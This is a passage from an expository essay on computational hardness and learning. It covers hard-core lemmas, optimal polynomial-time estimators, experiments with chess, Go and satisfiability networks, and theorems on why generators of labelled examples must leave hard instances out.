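| C | 10% | 30% | 3% | 6% |
| Total | 100% | 41% | 5% | 10% |

Casacuberta and colleagues prove that each group has its own hard core, twice the size of the group's minority. In group C, the hard core consists of all the satisfiable formulas and an equal number of randomly chosen unsatisfiable ones. The tests can hardly distinguish the two kinds within the group, so they can't do much better than chance on an even mixture of them. With ε = 0.001, no test correctly classifies more than about 50.2% of the hard core in group C, or 51.1% in group B, where the guarantee is weaker because the minority is smaller.

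This version of the lemma doesn't assume that the concept is hard. For an easy concept, the groups can be nearly pure and the hard cores very small. If every network of a suitable size errs on at least 5% of inputs, the minorities must add up to at least 5% of inputs. Otherwise, a network could err on fewer than 5% by identifying each input's group and giving that group's majority answer. The hard cores then add up to at least 10%, which is Holenstein's result.

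The probabilities are calibrated for the groups, but not for the hard core. The network gives every formula in group B a 95% chance of being satisfiable, which is correct for the group as a whole, but only half of the formulas in its hard core are satisfiable. None of the tests can recognise the hard core either. It makes up 10% of group B, so a test that picked it out would show a discrepancy of 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.045, which is 45 times the tolerance.

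For a formula in the hard core, the network can hold a calibrated probability for some larger group that contains it. It can't determine whether the formula itself is satisfiable, and in group B it also can't detect that the formula is harder than its neighbours. To abstain on the hard core, it would have to abstain on the whole group. A network much larger than the tests might do better, but applying the theorem to larger tests would give new groups with hard cores of their own.

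Later work extends these results. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) uses multicalibration to prove a hard-core lemma for functions with graded values, which could include the expected score of a game position. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) studies how random a concept's labels look to efficient tests. It shows that the regularity lemma's condition plus a weaker form of calibration is enough to relate this apparent randomness to how hard the labels are to predict.

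### The best efficient estimate

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, reaches a similar view from probability theory. Suppose a car passes with the licence plate 7614829 and a friend offers a bet on whether the number is prime. About one in 16 numbers of this size is prime. The number is odd and isn't divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the chance to about 22% by Kosoy's calculation (24% without rounding). It isn't prime, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099. The number contains all the information needed to settle the question, so the person betting is uncertain only because they lack the time to work it out.

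Kosoy defines the right probability as the one with the smallest error that an efficient algorithm can achieve. An efficient algorithm P is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* for a concept and a distribution if, for every other efficient algorithm Q,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(x) - g(x))^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x) - g(x))^2\big] + \text{a negligible amount}.$$

If an efficient test could detect a pattern in P's errors, adding a small multiple of that test to P would reduce the squared error, as in the construction of h above. An optimal estimator's errors therefore have no pattern that an efficient test can detect, up to a small tolerance. P is itself efficient, so one such test is whether P's estimate is between 20% and 25%. Among inputs with estimates in that range, close to 20–25% must be yes-instances, provided that the range covers a large enough share of inputs. Kosoy also proves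 that the estimates obey counterparts of the usual rules for adding and conditioning probabilities.

A concept can have an optimal estimator without having a good heuristic with errors. Kosoy shows that if one-way functions exist, then for some distributional problems the constant 1/2 is an optimal estimator, even though it contains no information about the individual instance. One example is guessing a suitable yes-or-no property of x from f(x), where f is a one-way function.

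### Stating a concept and deciding it

One objection is that a network holds more than a probability if it has ample room for both the definition of satisfiability and a search program. The person in Kosoy's example knows exactly what a prime number is, and could have settled the bet by trying the primes in order up to the 58th, which is 271. On this view, the network represents the concept fully, and the percentages only reflect how little time it had.

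A network can represent a concept in two senses. It can *state* the concept if it has the definition in a usable form and can apply it to small instances, check a certificate or carry out a search. It can *decide* the concept on some range of inputs if it labels them correctly within its time limit. The hard-core and regularity lemmas concern only deciding. A network may be able to state a concept perfectly and still do no better than chance on that concept's hard core.

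The objection is right that being able to state the concept adds something. If someone gives the network a satisfying assignment for a formula in group C, the network can confirm that the formula is satisfiable, whereas the simulator h would still output 30%. The definition also holds for every distribution. If a different tool generated the formulas, 80% of those in group C might be satisfiable, and the 30% estimate would be far too low.

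Running the search can also improve the estimate. Suppose 30 of 100 formulas from group C are satisfiable, and a search longer than any of the tests finds satisfying assignments for 10 of them. Those 10 are certainly satisfiable. Of the other 90 formulas, 20 are satisfiable, so the network should now give each of those 90 about a 22% chance of being satisfiable.

Whether more time eventually removes the hard core depends on the distribution. A network that searches for longer corresponds to a larger circuit, so we have to apply the lemma again at the new size. If the concept is easy on average for this distribution, some polynomial amount of computation makes the hard core as small as we like. If the concept is hard on average for circuits of every polynomial size, a sizeable hard core remains at every polynomial limit, and the search will run out of time on many of its formulas. For some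 statements, nobody knows how long deciding would take. One of Kosoy's examples is the statement that there are no odd perfect numbers (a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors).

### What training finds

These theorems concern which networks exist, so their limits on accuracy apply to every network of the relevant size, however it was trained. The positive results carry over to trained networks much less easily. Casacuberta and colleagues count only the computation needed to evaluate h, and note that learning h from labelled examples may be intractable even if the concept is easy. For instance, if the concept g is itself one of the tests, h can equal g, but finding g from examples might require breaking a cipher.

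Each correction in the construction of h requires a test that finds a discrepancy. Many multicalibration algorithms assume a subroutine, called an agnostic learner, that supplies such a test. These theorems do not show that gradient descent can replace it.

Kosoy proves two existence theorems. The first is that every distributional problem has an estimator that is optimal in a somewhat weaker sense, if the algorithm may receive a short piece of extra information for each input size. That information can be the best program of limited length and running time, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find that program.

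The second theorem includes a learning procedure for problems where an efficient sampler can produce instances together with unbiased estimates of their labels. The procedure tries every program of up to $l$ bits on $l^4$ samples and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. When $l$ is 20, it runs about two million programs on 160,000 samples each. The number of programs doubles with every additional bit, so nobody could use this method to choose the weights of a large network.

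A trained network may therefore fall short of what the theory allows on the hard core, for example by giving every formula in a group a 99% probability of being satisfiable when only 70% of them are. Correct labels for a random sample of a few hundred formulas from that group would expose the error.

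## Networks trained on game values and satisfiability

Researchers have tested networks on several concepts that are hard in general, including the value of a chess position, winning play in Go and the satisfiability of formulas. The tests use fixed-size boards and fairly short formulas. Since the theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, the experiments can illustrate the theory but can't prove it.

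A network may fail on some inputs because they need more computation than it can perform, or because its training data contained too few inputs like them. Two checks help separate these causes. If a simple program labels the same inputs correctly with little computation, hardness isn't the explanation. If a network of the same size succeeds after training on more inputs of that kind, the original data contained too few.

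### Chess without search

Nobody can work out the true value of most chess positions, so the training labels have to come from a program that estimates it. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million games people had played on the website Lichess. They ran the chess engine Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position to estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

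A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. It scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score, without examining replies. It found the entire winning sequence in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. Stockfish, with 50 milliseconds per move, solved 99.8%.

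In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. (A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them.) Against other programs, its rating was only 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that had labelled its training data. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely than people do, that people resign lost positions the network might fail to win, and that ratings among people and among programs may not be comparable.

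Some of the errors that remain on ordinary positions probably come from limited computation. AlphaZero, an earlier program that learned by playing itself, solved 82.0% of the same puzzles with its value network alone, and 95.6% when its networks guided a search of 400 simulated continuations per move. For Leela Chess Zero, a similar program, search raised the figure from 95.9% to 99.6%. Adding layers to a smaller network didn't have the same effect. When Ruoss and colleagues varied its depth without changing its number of parameters, it solved 79.5% of puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32.

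Other errors came from the labels. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so the network couldn't distinguish a mate in three moves from a mate in five. It sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to finish the game. They worked around this by using Stockfish to choose the move whenever both the network and Stockfish scored all five of the network's best moves above 99%.

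### Chess positions outside the training data

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size on the same collection of positions, but only to reproduce Stockfish's best move. They first removed all positions that can arise only after a pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens. These made up just 0.43% of the data. They then compared the network's moves with Stockfish's on familiar and unfamiliar positions:

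| Test positions | Similar positions in training? | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | Yes | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | No | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | Yes | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Game positions with more pieces of one type than usual | No | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
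| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | No | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Many knights and rooks against a lone king | No | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The puzzles allow the clearest comparison because each usually has only one good move. Removing the promotion positions from training lowered the network's puzzle score by about three percentage points. The other rows are harder to interpret because a position may have many good moves, and the network's move may be a different good one from Stockfish's.

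In the last row, White has two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights, and Black has only a king. A typical board of this kind has perhaps 70 legal moves, so a random legal move would be among Stockfish's top ten about 14% of the time. The network did no better than that. It had learned how the pieces move, but not how to choose good moves in these positions. They are easy for a program that searches a few moves ahead, because White's advantage is enormous, so the network's failure is not evidence about the hardness of chess.

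Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. Against people on Lichess, however, its ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so their play gets worse in Chess960 too, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

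The network did worst in Horde, a variant where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. It came last in the tournament and had a Lichess rating of 1178. Horde changes how Black wins, so it changes the concept as well as the distribution of positions, and a network with perfect knowledge of standard chess could still evaluate Horde positions wrongly.

### Losing positions for superhuman Go programs

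The tests on unusual chess positions used boards that researchers chose in advance. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained a second program to find positions where KataGo fails. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and it learned by playing against itself. Its network outputs candidate moves and an estimated chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

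The opponent, called the adversary, trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then captured all of it. It won all 1,000 test games against KataGo without search and 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 search visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is well beyond the best human players. At ten million visits, where KataGo needs over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

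The adversary otherwise plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. Its strategy is simple enough that one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often fell sharply only one move before the capture. More search helped, but less than one might expect, probably because the search evaluates positions with the same network and so detects the danger only if it goes deep enough to reach the capture.

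The adversary trains after KataGo's weights are fixed, just as the distribution in the theorem on solver-specific hard distributions depends on the solver. But the adversary's success doesn't show that ring positions are computationally hard. Amateurs can judge them, and a few lines of code can trace a connected group of stones and count the empty points next to it. A better explanation is that ring positions rarely come up in self-play. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) consider self-play a likely cause, because a program explores little when its opponent has the same strengths and habits, but they haven't tested this explanation directly.

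Adding ring positions to the training data did not remove the weakness, which suggests that thin data was not the whole problem. KataGo's developers began adding them in December 2022, in 0.08% of the program's self-play games. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a later KataGo network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After further training, however, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but in a slightly different way.

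Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **More training on ring positions.** A newly trained adversary won 56% of games against KataGo's network from May 2024, at 65,536 visits. Another adversary used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games against a network from December 2023 at 512 visits.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computation, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.
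- **A different architecture.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a transformer instead. An adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

The defences increased the computation needed to attack KataGo. Training it on ring positions or against adversaries also protected it well against attacks it had already seen, but not against rings of other sizes and shapes, which people find no harder to handle. KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings but not a general rule for them. More varied examples might still fix this, but finding them takes most of the computation. Training the adversaries in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training the defences.

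### Logic problems from two sampling schemes

It is hard to say what a network would need to compute to play Go perfectly. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) chose a task simple enough to specify the computation it requires. Each problem gives some facts, such as "Alice is happy", and some rules, such as "if Alice is happy and kind, she is calm". The network must decide whether a further statement follows. An efficient program can do this by applying the rules repeatedly until they yield no new facts. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, by hand so that it solved every problem in their range, which shows that BERT had enough computation and capacity for the task.

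They then trained BERT on random problems, using two ways of generating them. The rules-first scheme picks random facts and rules and works out the answers. The labels-first scheme decides at random which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that agree with this. Accuracy depended on how many steps of reasoning a problem required:

| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
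|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Both schemes can generate every problem in the range, so BERT was never tested on a kind of problem that its training distribution excluded. This doesn't guarantee domination in Levin's sense, because a problem can still be far rarer under one scheme than under the other. The network trained on labels-first problems erred on about 0.1% of two-step problems from that scheme and 47% of those from the rules-first scheme. By the domination bound, some two-step problems must be several hundred times as likely under the rules-first scheme as under the labels-first one.

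BERT had partly learned shortcuts. A statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules. Among rules-first problems, the correct answer was "yes" for 92.7% of those with 80 rules but only 49.9% of those with 38. Zhang and colleagues removed the correlation between rule count and answer for problems with up to 80 rules by discarding some examples and generating others. BERT's accuracy on six-step problems from the labels-first scheme then rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

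Removing all such shortcuts would require generating many more problems. Zhang and colleagues considered three features, including the number of facts and the number of rules. To balance the answers for just one combination of the features' values, they would have needed to generate at least 56 times as many problems.

Training BERT on a mixture of both schemes seemed to work, with 95.6% accuracy on six-step problems from the mixture. But accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% after a slight change to the labels-first scheme that allowed more alternative proofs. BERT could represent the right procedure and had hundreds of thousands of examples, so neither hardness nor a small training set explains this failure well. Training found a different procedure that was almost as accurate on the training examples.

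### Satisfiability near the threshold

Satisfiability is NP-complete, so here the inputs might be hard for any efficient program. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on about 5,000 random formulas with at most 10 variables. Some formulas were written as lists of clauses and others as puzzles about ordering dishes for a group with different tastes. The models had to find a satisfying assignment or report that none existed. The researchers did not train the models for this task, and nobody outside the companies that built them knows exactly what similar problems their training data contained.

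GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 had high accuracy on formulas with few or many clauses per variable, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold of 4.27 clauses per variable. DeepSeek R1, which had been trained to write long chains of reasoning, was more accurate near the threshold than the others were on the easy formulas away from it. These models came out in 2024 and early 2025, so we can't tell from their scores how well current models would do.

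The drop near the threshold looks like the effect of computational hardness, but the formulas are too small for that. Ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments, which an ordinary program can check in a fraction of a second. The models may instead have done well on easy formulas because guessing works better there. A random assignment satisfies each three-literal clause with probability 7/8. With 10 variables and 10 clauses, it satisfies the whole formula with probability

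$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{10} \approx 26\%,$$

but with 43 clauses, near the threshold, the probability is only about 0.3%. This fits a further result from Hazra and colleagues, who found that all the models except R1 were more accurate on formulas with more satisfying assignments.

The models other than R1 also did worse near the threshold on formulas with two literals per clause, although a fast algorithm solves all of those. R1 was almost always right about them. On three-literal formulas, its written reasoning resembled a conventional search, in which it set variables and backtracked to try other values when it reached a contradiction. When it failed, it had often stopped too early, missed a clause or treated a variable as still set after undoing that choice. The same search without these errors would have found the answer.

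High accuracy on random formulas can also be misleading, because a model can score well away from the threshold just by counting clauses. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) therefore examines whether accuracy and similar measures reliably test reasoning on such formulas.

Newer open-weight models still make errors that a simple check would catch. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports how often seven of them labeled unsatisfiable formulas from one generator as satisfiable. Llama-3.3 70B-Instruct, which isn't trained for long reasoning, did so for 88.3% of the formulas. The other six ranged from 10.5% (Qwen3-Next 80B) to 34.0% (QwQ 32B). If a model had been required to give a satisfying assignment, substituting the values into the formula would have exposed every one of these errors. None of the seven is among the strongest models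 of 2026, and the figures cover only one type of formula.

Larger formulas are a better test of hardness. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026), Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues compared conventional algorithms with graph neural networks, which can represent a formula as a network of variables and clauses. According to *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), their benchmark includes formulas with three literals per clause, 16 to 256 variables, and 3 to 5 clauses per variable. Trying every assignment is infeasible at 256 variables, but the conventional algorithms still did better than the neural networks, so hardness alone can't explain the networks' errors. To learn more about hardness, researchers would need formulas that also defeat the conventional algorithms, and another way to obtain correct labels for them.

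## How labelled examples of hard problems are produced

People normally label a formula by running a solver on it, so correct labels are hardest to get for formulas that no available solver can solve. A supervisor with limited computation can still get guaranteed correct labels by solving small cases, altering solved cases, building an instance around its answer, or waiting for events to reveal the answer, though these methods work on different inputs.

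A program can decide whether any formula with 30 variables is satisfiable by trying all of its roughly one billion assignments, and good solvers can decide many industrial formulas that are far larger. The supervisor has to discard the formulas on which the solver runs out of time, so the labelled set contains only inputs that an efficient program can already decide.

One solved formula can be turned into many. Renaming its variables or reordering its clauses never changes the answer. Adding clauses that a known satisfying assignment makes true keeps a satisfiable formula satisfiable, and adding any clauses keeps an unsatisfiable one unsatisfiable. Machine-learning researchers call this data augmentation. It produces formulas much too large for the supervisor to solve from scratch, but they keep much of the original formula's structure. A huge unsatisfiable formula made this way still contains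 the small one it was built from, and a solver that finds the small one can ignore the rest.

A *planted instance* is one that somebody builds together with its answer. To plant a satisfying assignment, the builder sets each of 1,000 variables by coin toss, draws random three-literal clauses and keeps those that the assignment satisfies. This requires no search and works at any size, but the clauses can contain clues to the hidden assignment. Of the seven ways an assignment can satisfy a clause, three make one literal true, three make two true and one makes all three true. Across these seven cases, 12 of the 21 literals are true, or 57%, instead of half. If every variable appears in 300 clauses, setting each variable to the value that makes most of its literals true recovers about 99% of the hidden assignment.

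Events sometimes reveal an answer that nobody could have worked out beforehand. When a program crashes in use, its developers learn that some input crashes it. This method can label problems that nobody can solve, but only those that come up in practice, and it often reveals only one of the two answers. In this example, years without a crash don't prove that no input would cause one.

Even a large supply of random, balanced and correctly labelled instances may contain no hard ones. In *Roughly Polynomial Time*, Faragó (2016) constructs a generator that produces such a supply for every *paddable* concept. A concept is paddable if an efficient program can write extra information into an instance and read it out again without changing the answer. All the familiar NP-complete concepts seem to be paddable. For instance, one can pad a satisfiability instance by appending harmless clauses over new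 variables.

The construction uses an artificial concept H, which contains every string of bits that has an odd number of ones or consists of a yes-instance of the original concept written twice. The doubled strings make H as hard as the original concept. But a string of odd length can't be a doubled string, so counting its ones decides whether it belongs to H. Padding makes it possible to translate efficiently between H and the original concept, one-to-one and in both directions. The generator picks a random string of odd length, counts its ones to get the label, translates the string into an instance of the original concept, and outputs that instance with the label. For instances of at least about 100 bits, it chooses among $2^{202}$ yes-instances and as many no-instances. Translating an instance back and counting the ones always gives the correct label.

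### Why a generator must leave instances out

In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) prove that if NP ≠ coNP, every efficient generator of correctly labelled examples for an NP-complete concept samples from an easier task. This holds whether the generator solves instances, alters instances whose labels are already known, or builds instances around planted solutions.

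Let G be an efficient program that reads random bits r and prints an instance x with its correct label. The number of random bits is at most polynomial in the length of x. Define

$$A = \{x : G(r) = (x, \text{yes}) \text{ for some } r\}, \qquad B = \{x : G(r) = (x, \text{no}) \text{ for some } r\}.$$

Anyone given an instance x from A and the bits r can rerun G on r and check that it outputs x with the label "yes". Since G never mislabels anything, r is a certificate for that label. The same check works for B and the label "no". The generated task of telling members of A from members of B therefore has short certificates for both answers, so it is in both NP and coNP.

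If G could print every instance, then every no-instance of the concept would have a short certificate, and the concept would be in coNP. The concept is NP-complete, so all of NP would be in coNP too, contrary to the assumption. So there are some instances that G cannot print.

A similar argument shows that the generated task isn't NP-hard unless NP = coNP. Suppose an efficient translation f sent every satisfiable formula into A and every unsatisfiable formula into B. Then for any unsatisfiable formula x, the bits r that make G print f(x) with the label "no" would prove that x is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof, which implies NP = coNP.

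The theorem counts an instance as left out only if G never prints it, however many times it runs. An instance that G prints once in $2^{1000}$ runs is covered. For satisfiability, the instances left out can all be unsatisfiable formulas. A generator can cover every satisfiable formula by picking a formula and an assignment at random and printing the formula if the assignment satisfies it. It has no comparable way to cover every unsatisfiable formula, because some have no short proof of unsatisfiability.

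Complexity theorists call two sets like A and B a *disjoint NP-pair*. According to *Survey of Disjoint NP-Pairs and Relations to Propositional Proof Systems* (Glaßer, Selman and Zhang, 2005), every such pair is equivalent, up to efficient translation, to telling satisfiable formulas from formulas that have a short refutation in some proof system. In this sense, whoever designs a generator also chooses a proof system for the no-instances. If that system is resolution, the generator misses the pigeon formulas and nearly all large unsatisfiable random formulas with a fixed ratio of clauses to variables, since both need exponentially long resolution proofs. A stronger system may have short proofs of the pigeon formulas, but if NP ≠ coNP, every proof system lacks short proofs for some unsatisfiable formulas.

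A generator also has to produce the covered instances often enough, because under the domination bound, low error on its output guarantees low error on a target distribution only if it gives each target input a probability comparable to the target's. Faragó cites a theorem by Osamu Watanabe that makes this look difficult even for yes-instances. Suppose that for every NP search problem and every computable distribution, some generator produced yes-instances with certificates as often as those instances occur under the distribution, up to a polynomial factor. Randomised algorithms could then determine in exponential time whether an exponentially long certificate exists, which theorists consider unlikely.

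### The experiment with database queries

Yehuda and colleagues tested a network on *conjunctive query containment*. A conjunctive query asks a database for everything that meets every condition in a list. One query is contained in another if, on every database, all its answers are also answers to the other. For example, "people who manage a manager" is contained in "people who manage someone". Deciding containment is NP-complete. The certificate is a mapping from the variables of the containing query to those of the contained one that turns each condition of the containing query into a condition of the contained one.

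Yehuda and colleagues produced training data in a common way, by sampling pairs of queries and then augmenting them. Their network was right 94.2% of the time on further data from the same generator. It was less accurate on the complete set of 537,477,120 small pairs and on newly sampled large pairs. They report that accuracy dropped by up to 30%, and warn that tests on generated data can overestimate how well a model does.

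The experiment supports that warning better than it supports the theorem. To measure accuracy on the small pairs, the researchers needed correct labels for all of them. A conventional program can therefore decide these pairs, so hardness doesn't explain the network's mistakes on them. More likely, the network had picked up regularities in the generator of its training data, as BERT did with logic problems from one sampling scheme. The theorem is about instances that no efficient generator produces with a correct label. An experiment could include those only if somebody spent much longer labelling them, for example a month of computing on one formula. Researchers must therefore choose between a little data from the right problem and a lot of data from an easier one, which Yehuda and colleagues call a catch-22.

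The theorem also restricts only the examples, so a student might still learn a procedure from easy formulas that works on other formulas. The program that tries every assignment, for example, is the same for five variables and for fifty. But the student's trainers couldn't confirm this with labels from an efficient generator, because the test set would have the same gaps as the training set.

### Tasks that only the builder can solve

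A task can be far too hard for any student without being NP-hard. Suppose someone multiplies two random 300-digit primes, publishes the product and a number M, and asks whether the smaller prime is below M. The two primes certify either answer, so the task is in both NP and coNP, and the person who chose them can label it in a fraction of a second. A student that always answered correctly could factor the product by halving the range of possible values for the smaller prime about 1,000 times.

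*The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* (Even, Selman and Yacobi, 1984) describes breaking a cipher in the same form. The generator picks a key and a message, and the question is whether the encrypted message, read as a number, is at most a given value. A student who always answered correctly could recover every message by binary search. Glaßer and colleagues note that secure public-key cryptography therefore requires disjoint NP-pairs whose two sets no efficient algorithm can separate.

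Halving the range works only if the student answers every question correctly, including rare ones. With a one-way function f, the builder can also make typical questions hard by picking x at random, publishing f(x) and asking about a suitably chosen yes-or-no property of x. No efficient student then does noticeably better than random guessing. The supervisor's labels are all correct and take very little computation to produce, but an efficient student learns nothing useful from them, however many it gets, because it could run the generator and produce such examples itself.

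Whether such instances exist depends on which of Impagliazzo's worlds we live in. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020) explain in *Average-case Complexity Through the Lens of Interactive Puzzles* that a generator can produce hard instances together with their certificates exactly when one-way functions exist.

### Reductions that ask several questions

Telling A from B is an example of what Even and colleagues call a *promise problem*. The instance is promised to belong to one of the two sets, and the solver may answer anything if the promise is false. This affects what "not NP-hard" means, because the proof above rules out only a reduction that turns each formula into a single instance of the generated task. It doesn't cover a *Turing reduction*, which can make many queries and choose each one based on earlier answers. Some of those queries may break the promise, and then no random bits certify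 the answers.

Even and colleagues found a promise problem whose input is a pair of formulas, exactly one of which is satisfiable. The question is whether it is the first. Both answers have certificates, since a satisfying assignment for either formula shows which one is satisfiable. Yet anyone with a solver for this problem could decide satisfiability by using it to guide a variable-by-variable search like the one in the proof by Gutfreund and colleagues. At each variable, the solver's answer determines whether the search continues with the formula where that variable is true or the one where it is false.

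If exactly one of the two formulas is satisfiable, the promise holds and the solver picks that one. If both are satisfiable, either choice works. If neither is, the solver's answer is arbitrary, but the search's final check of the values fails regardless. The search therefore finds a satisfying assignment whenever one exists.

This problem doesn't refute Yehuda and colleagues' result, because no efficient generator can print all its instances with correct labels if NP ≠ coNP. Such a generator would have to print every pair made up of an obviously true formula and an unsatisfiable one, and its random bits would then prove that the second formula is unsatisfiable. The problem's promise is therefore too hard to certify, whereas a generator's random bits certify its own promise by showing that x is in A or B.

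Even and colleagues conjectured that no disjoint NP-pair is NP-hard, even under Turing reductions. Glaßer and colleagues point out that this conjecture implies NP ≠ coNP, but nobody has derived it from NP ≠ coNP. Yehuda and colleagues' result is a theorem for reductions that translate one instance into one instance, but it depends on this further conjecture for Turing reductions, which can make many queries. Their conclusion that a generator must leave out some instances does not depend on the conjecture.

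### When labels contain errors

Human supervisors make mistakes, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A supervisor who writes "unsatisfiable" whenever a one-minute search fails can label every formula. But a complete record of the work no longer proves that the label is correct, since a one-minute search can also fail on a satisfiable formula. Most human labelling of difficult material works this way, because people asked for a judgement usually give one. What a student learns from such labels depends on which examples are mislabelled.

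### True statements without known proofs

A supervisor can also be certain of a label without having the kind of certificate the concept calls for. For example, a primality test can show that a 600-digit number is composite without finding any of its factors.

Pass and Venkitasubramaniam study a game that Gurevich proposed, in which a challenger samples a statement and a solver has to find a certificate for it. If the solver finds none, it may be impossible to tell whether the statement was too difficult or false. The challenger can avoid this problem by sampling only true statements. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam prove that the game can remain hard even then. If some NP concept is hard on average at all large input lengths, then there is a samplable distribution that produces only true statements, and no efficient algorithm reliably finds certificates for them.

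The challenger has two natural ways to be sure that a statement is true. It can sample the statement together with a certificate, which gives hard statements only if one-way functions exist. Or it can use a problem where every instance has a solution, such as finding two inputs that a program maps to the same output when the program has more possible inputs than outputs. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam show that if NP is hard on average in their sense, at least one of the two methods produces hard statements. In Pessiland, which has no one-way functions, the second method must produce them.

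Their proof begins with a puzzle where the challenger sends a random string r, and nearly every r has a solution that is easy to check but hard to find. To get rid of the few strings without a solution, they let the solver first name a list of strings $z_1, \dots, z_\ell$, where ℓ is the length of r. After seeing r, the solver only has to solve the puzzle for one of the strings $r \oplus z_i$, which is r with its bits flipped wherever $z_i$ has a one. Suppose that 99% of all 1,000-bit strings have a solution. With 1,000 random strings on the list, a given r is left without any solvable version with probability $(1/100)^{1000}$. The probability that this happens to even one of the $2^{1000}$ possible strings r is at most

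$$2^{1000} \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{1000} = \left(\tfrac{1}{50}\right)^{1000}.$$

Some list therefore works for every r, and a solver with unlimited time can always win.

The solver now has to send its list before the challenger moves, so the puzzle is no longer one question followed by one answer. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam restore that form by having the challenger send many random strings at once, after which the solver sends one list and a solution for each string. They prove that this keeps the puzzle hard if one-way functions don't exist. The random strings then form an instance that always has a solution, which the challenger doesn't know either. If one-way functions do exist, the challenger can pick x and publish f(x), where f is a one-way function.

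If every statement in a distribution is labelled "true", a student that always answers "true" makes no mistakes. Its perfect accuracy doesn't show whether it can prove any of the statements. If the challenger used the second method, the supervisor has no proof to show the student either.

### Synthetic mathematics and code

Developers of AI systems often build training problems from answers. AlphaGeometry2, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, learned olympiad geometry largely from synthetic theorems. Its generator draws a random diagram and runs a deduction program to derive whatever facts it can. It then picks one of these facts and traces the derivation back to the premises that fact depends on. The proof may use points that are not in the theorem's statement, which a solver would have to invent but the generator already has in its diagram. The generator reaches only theorems that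 the deduction program can prove once the right points are in place. These turned out to cover much of the geometry in the International Mathematical Olympiad, since AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50 problems in its test set from 2000 to 2024.

For code, the 2025 project SWE-smith starts with working software and its tests, introduces faults automatically and keeps the changes that make some test fail. The student must repair the program, and the original version is a known solution. This method can produce tens of thousands of repair tasks, but the tasks can't include faults that the existing tests miss. It also doesn't cover software whose whole design is wrong, because no correct version exists to start from.

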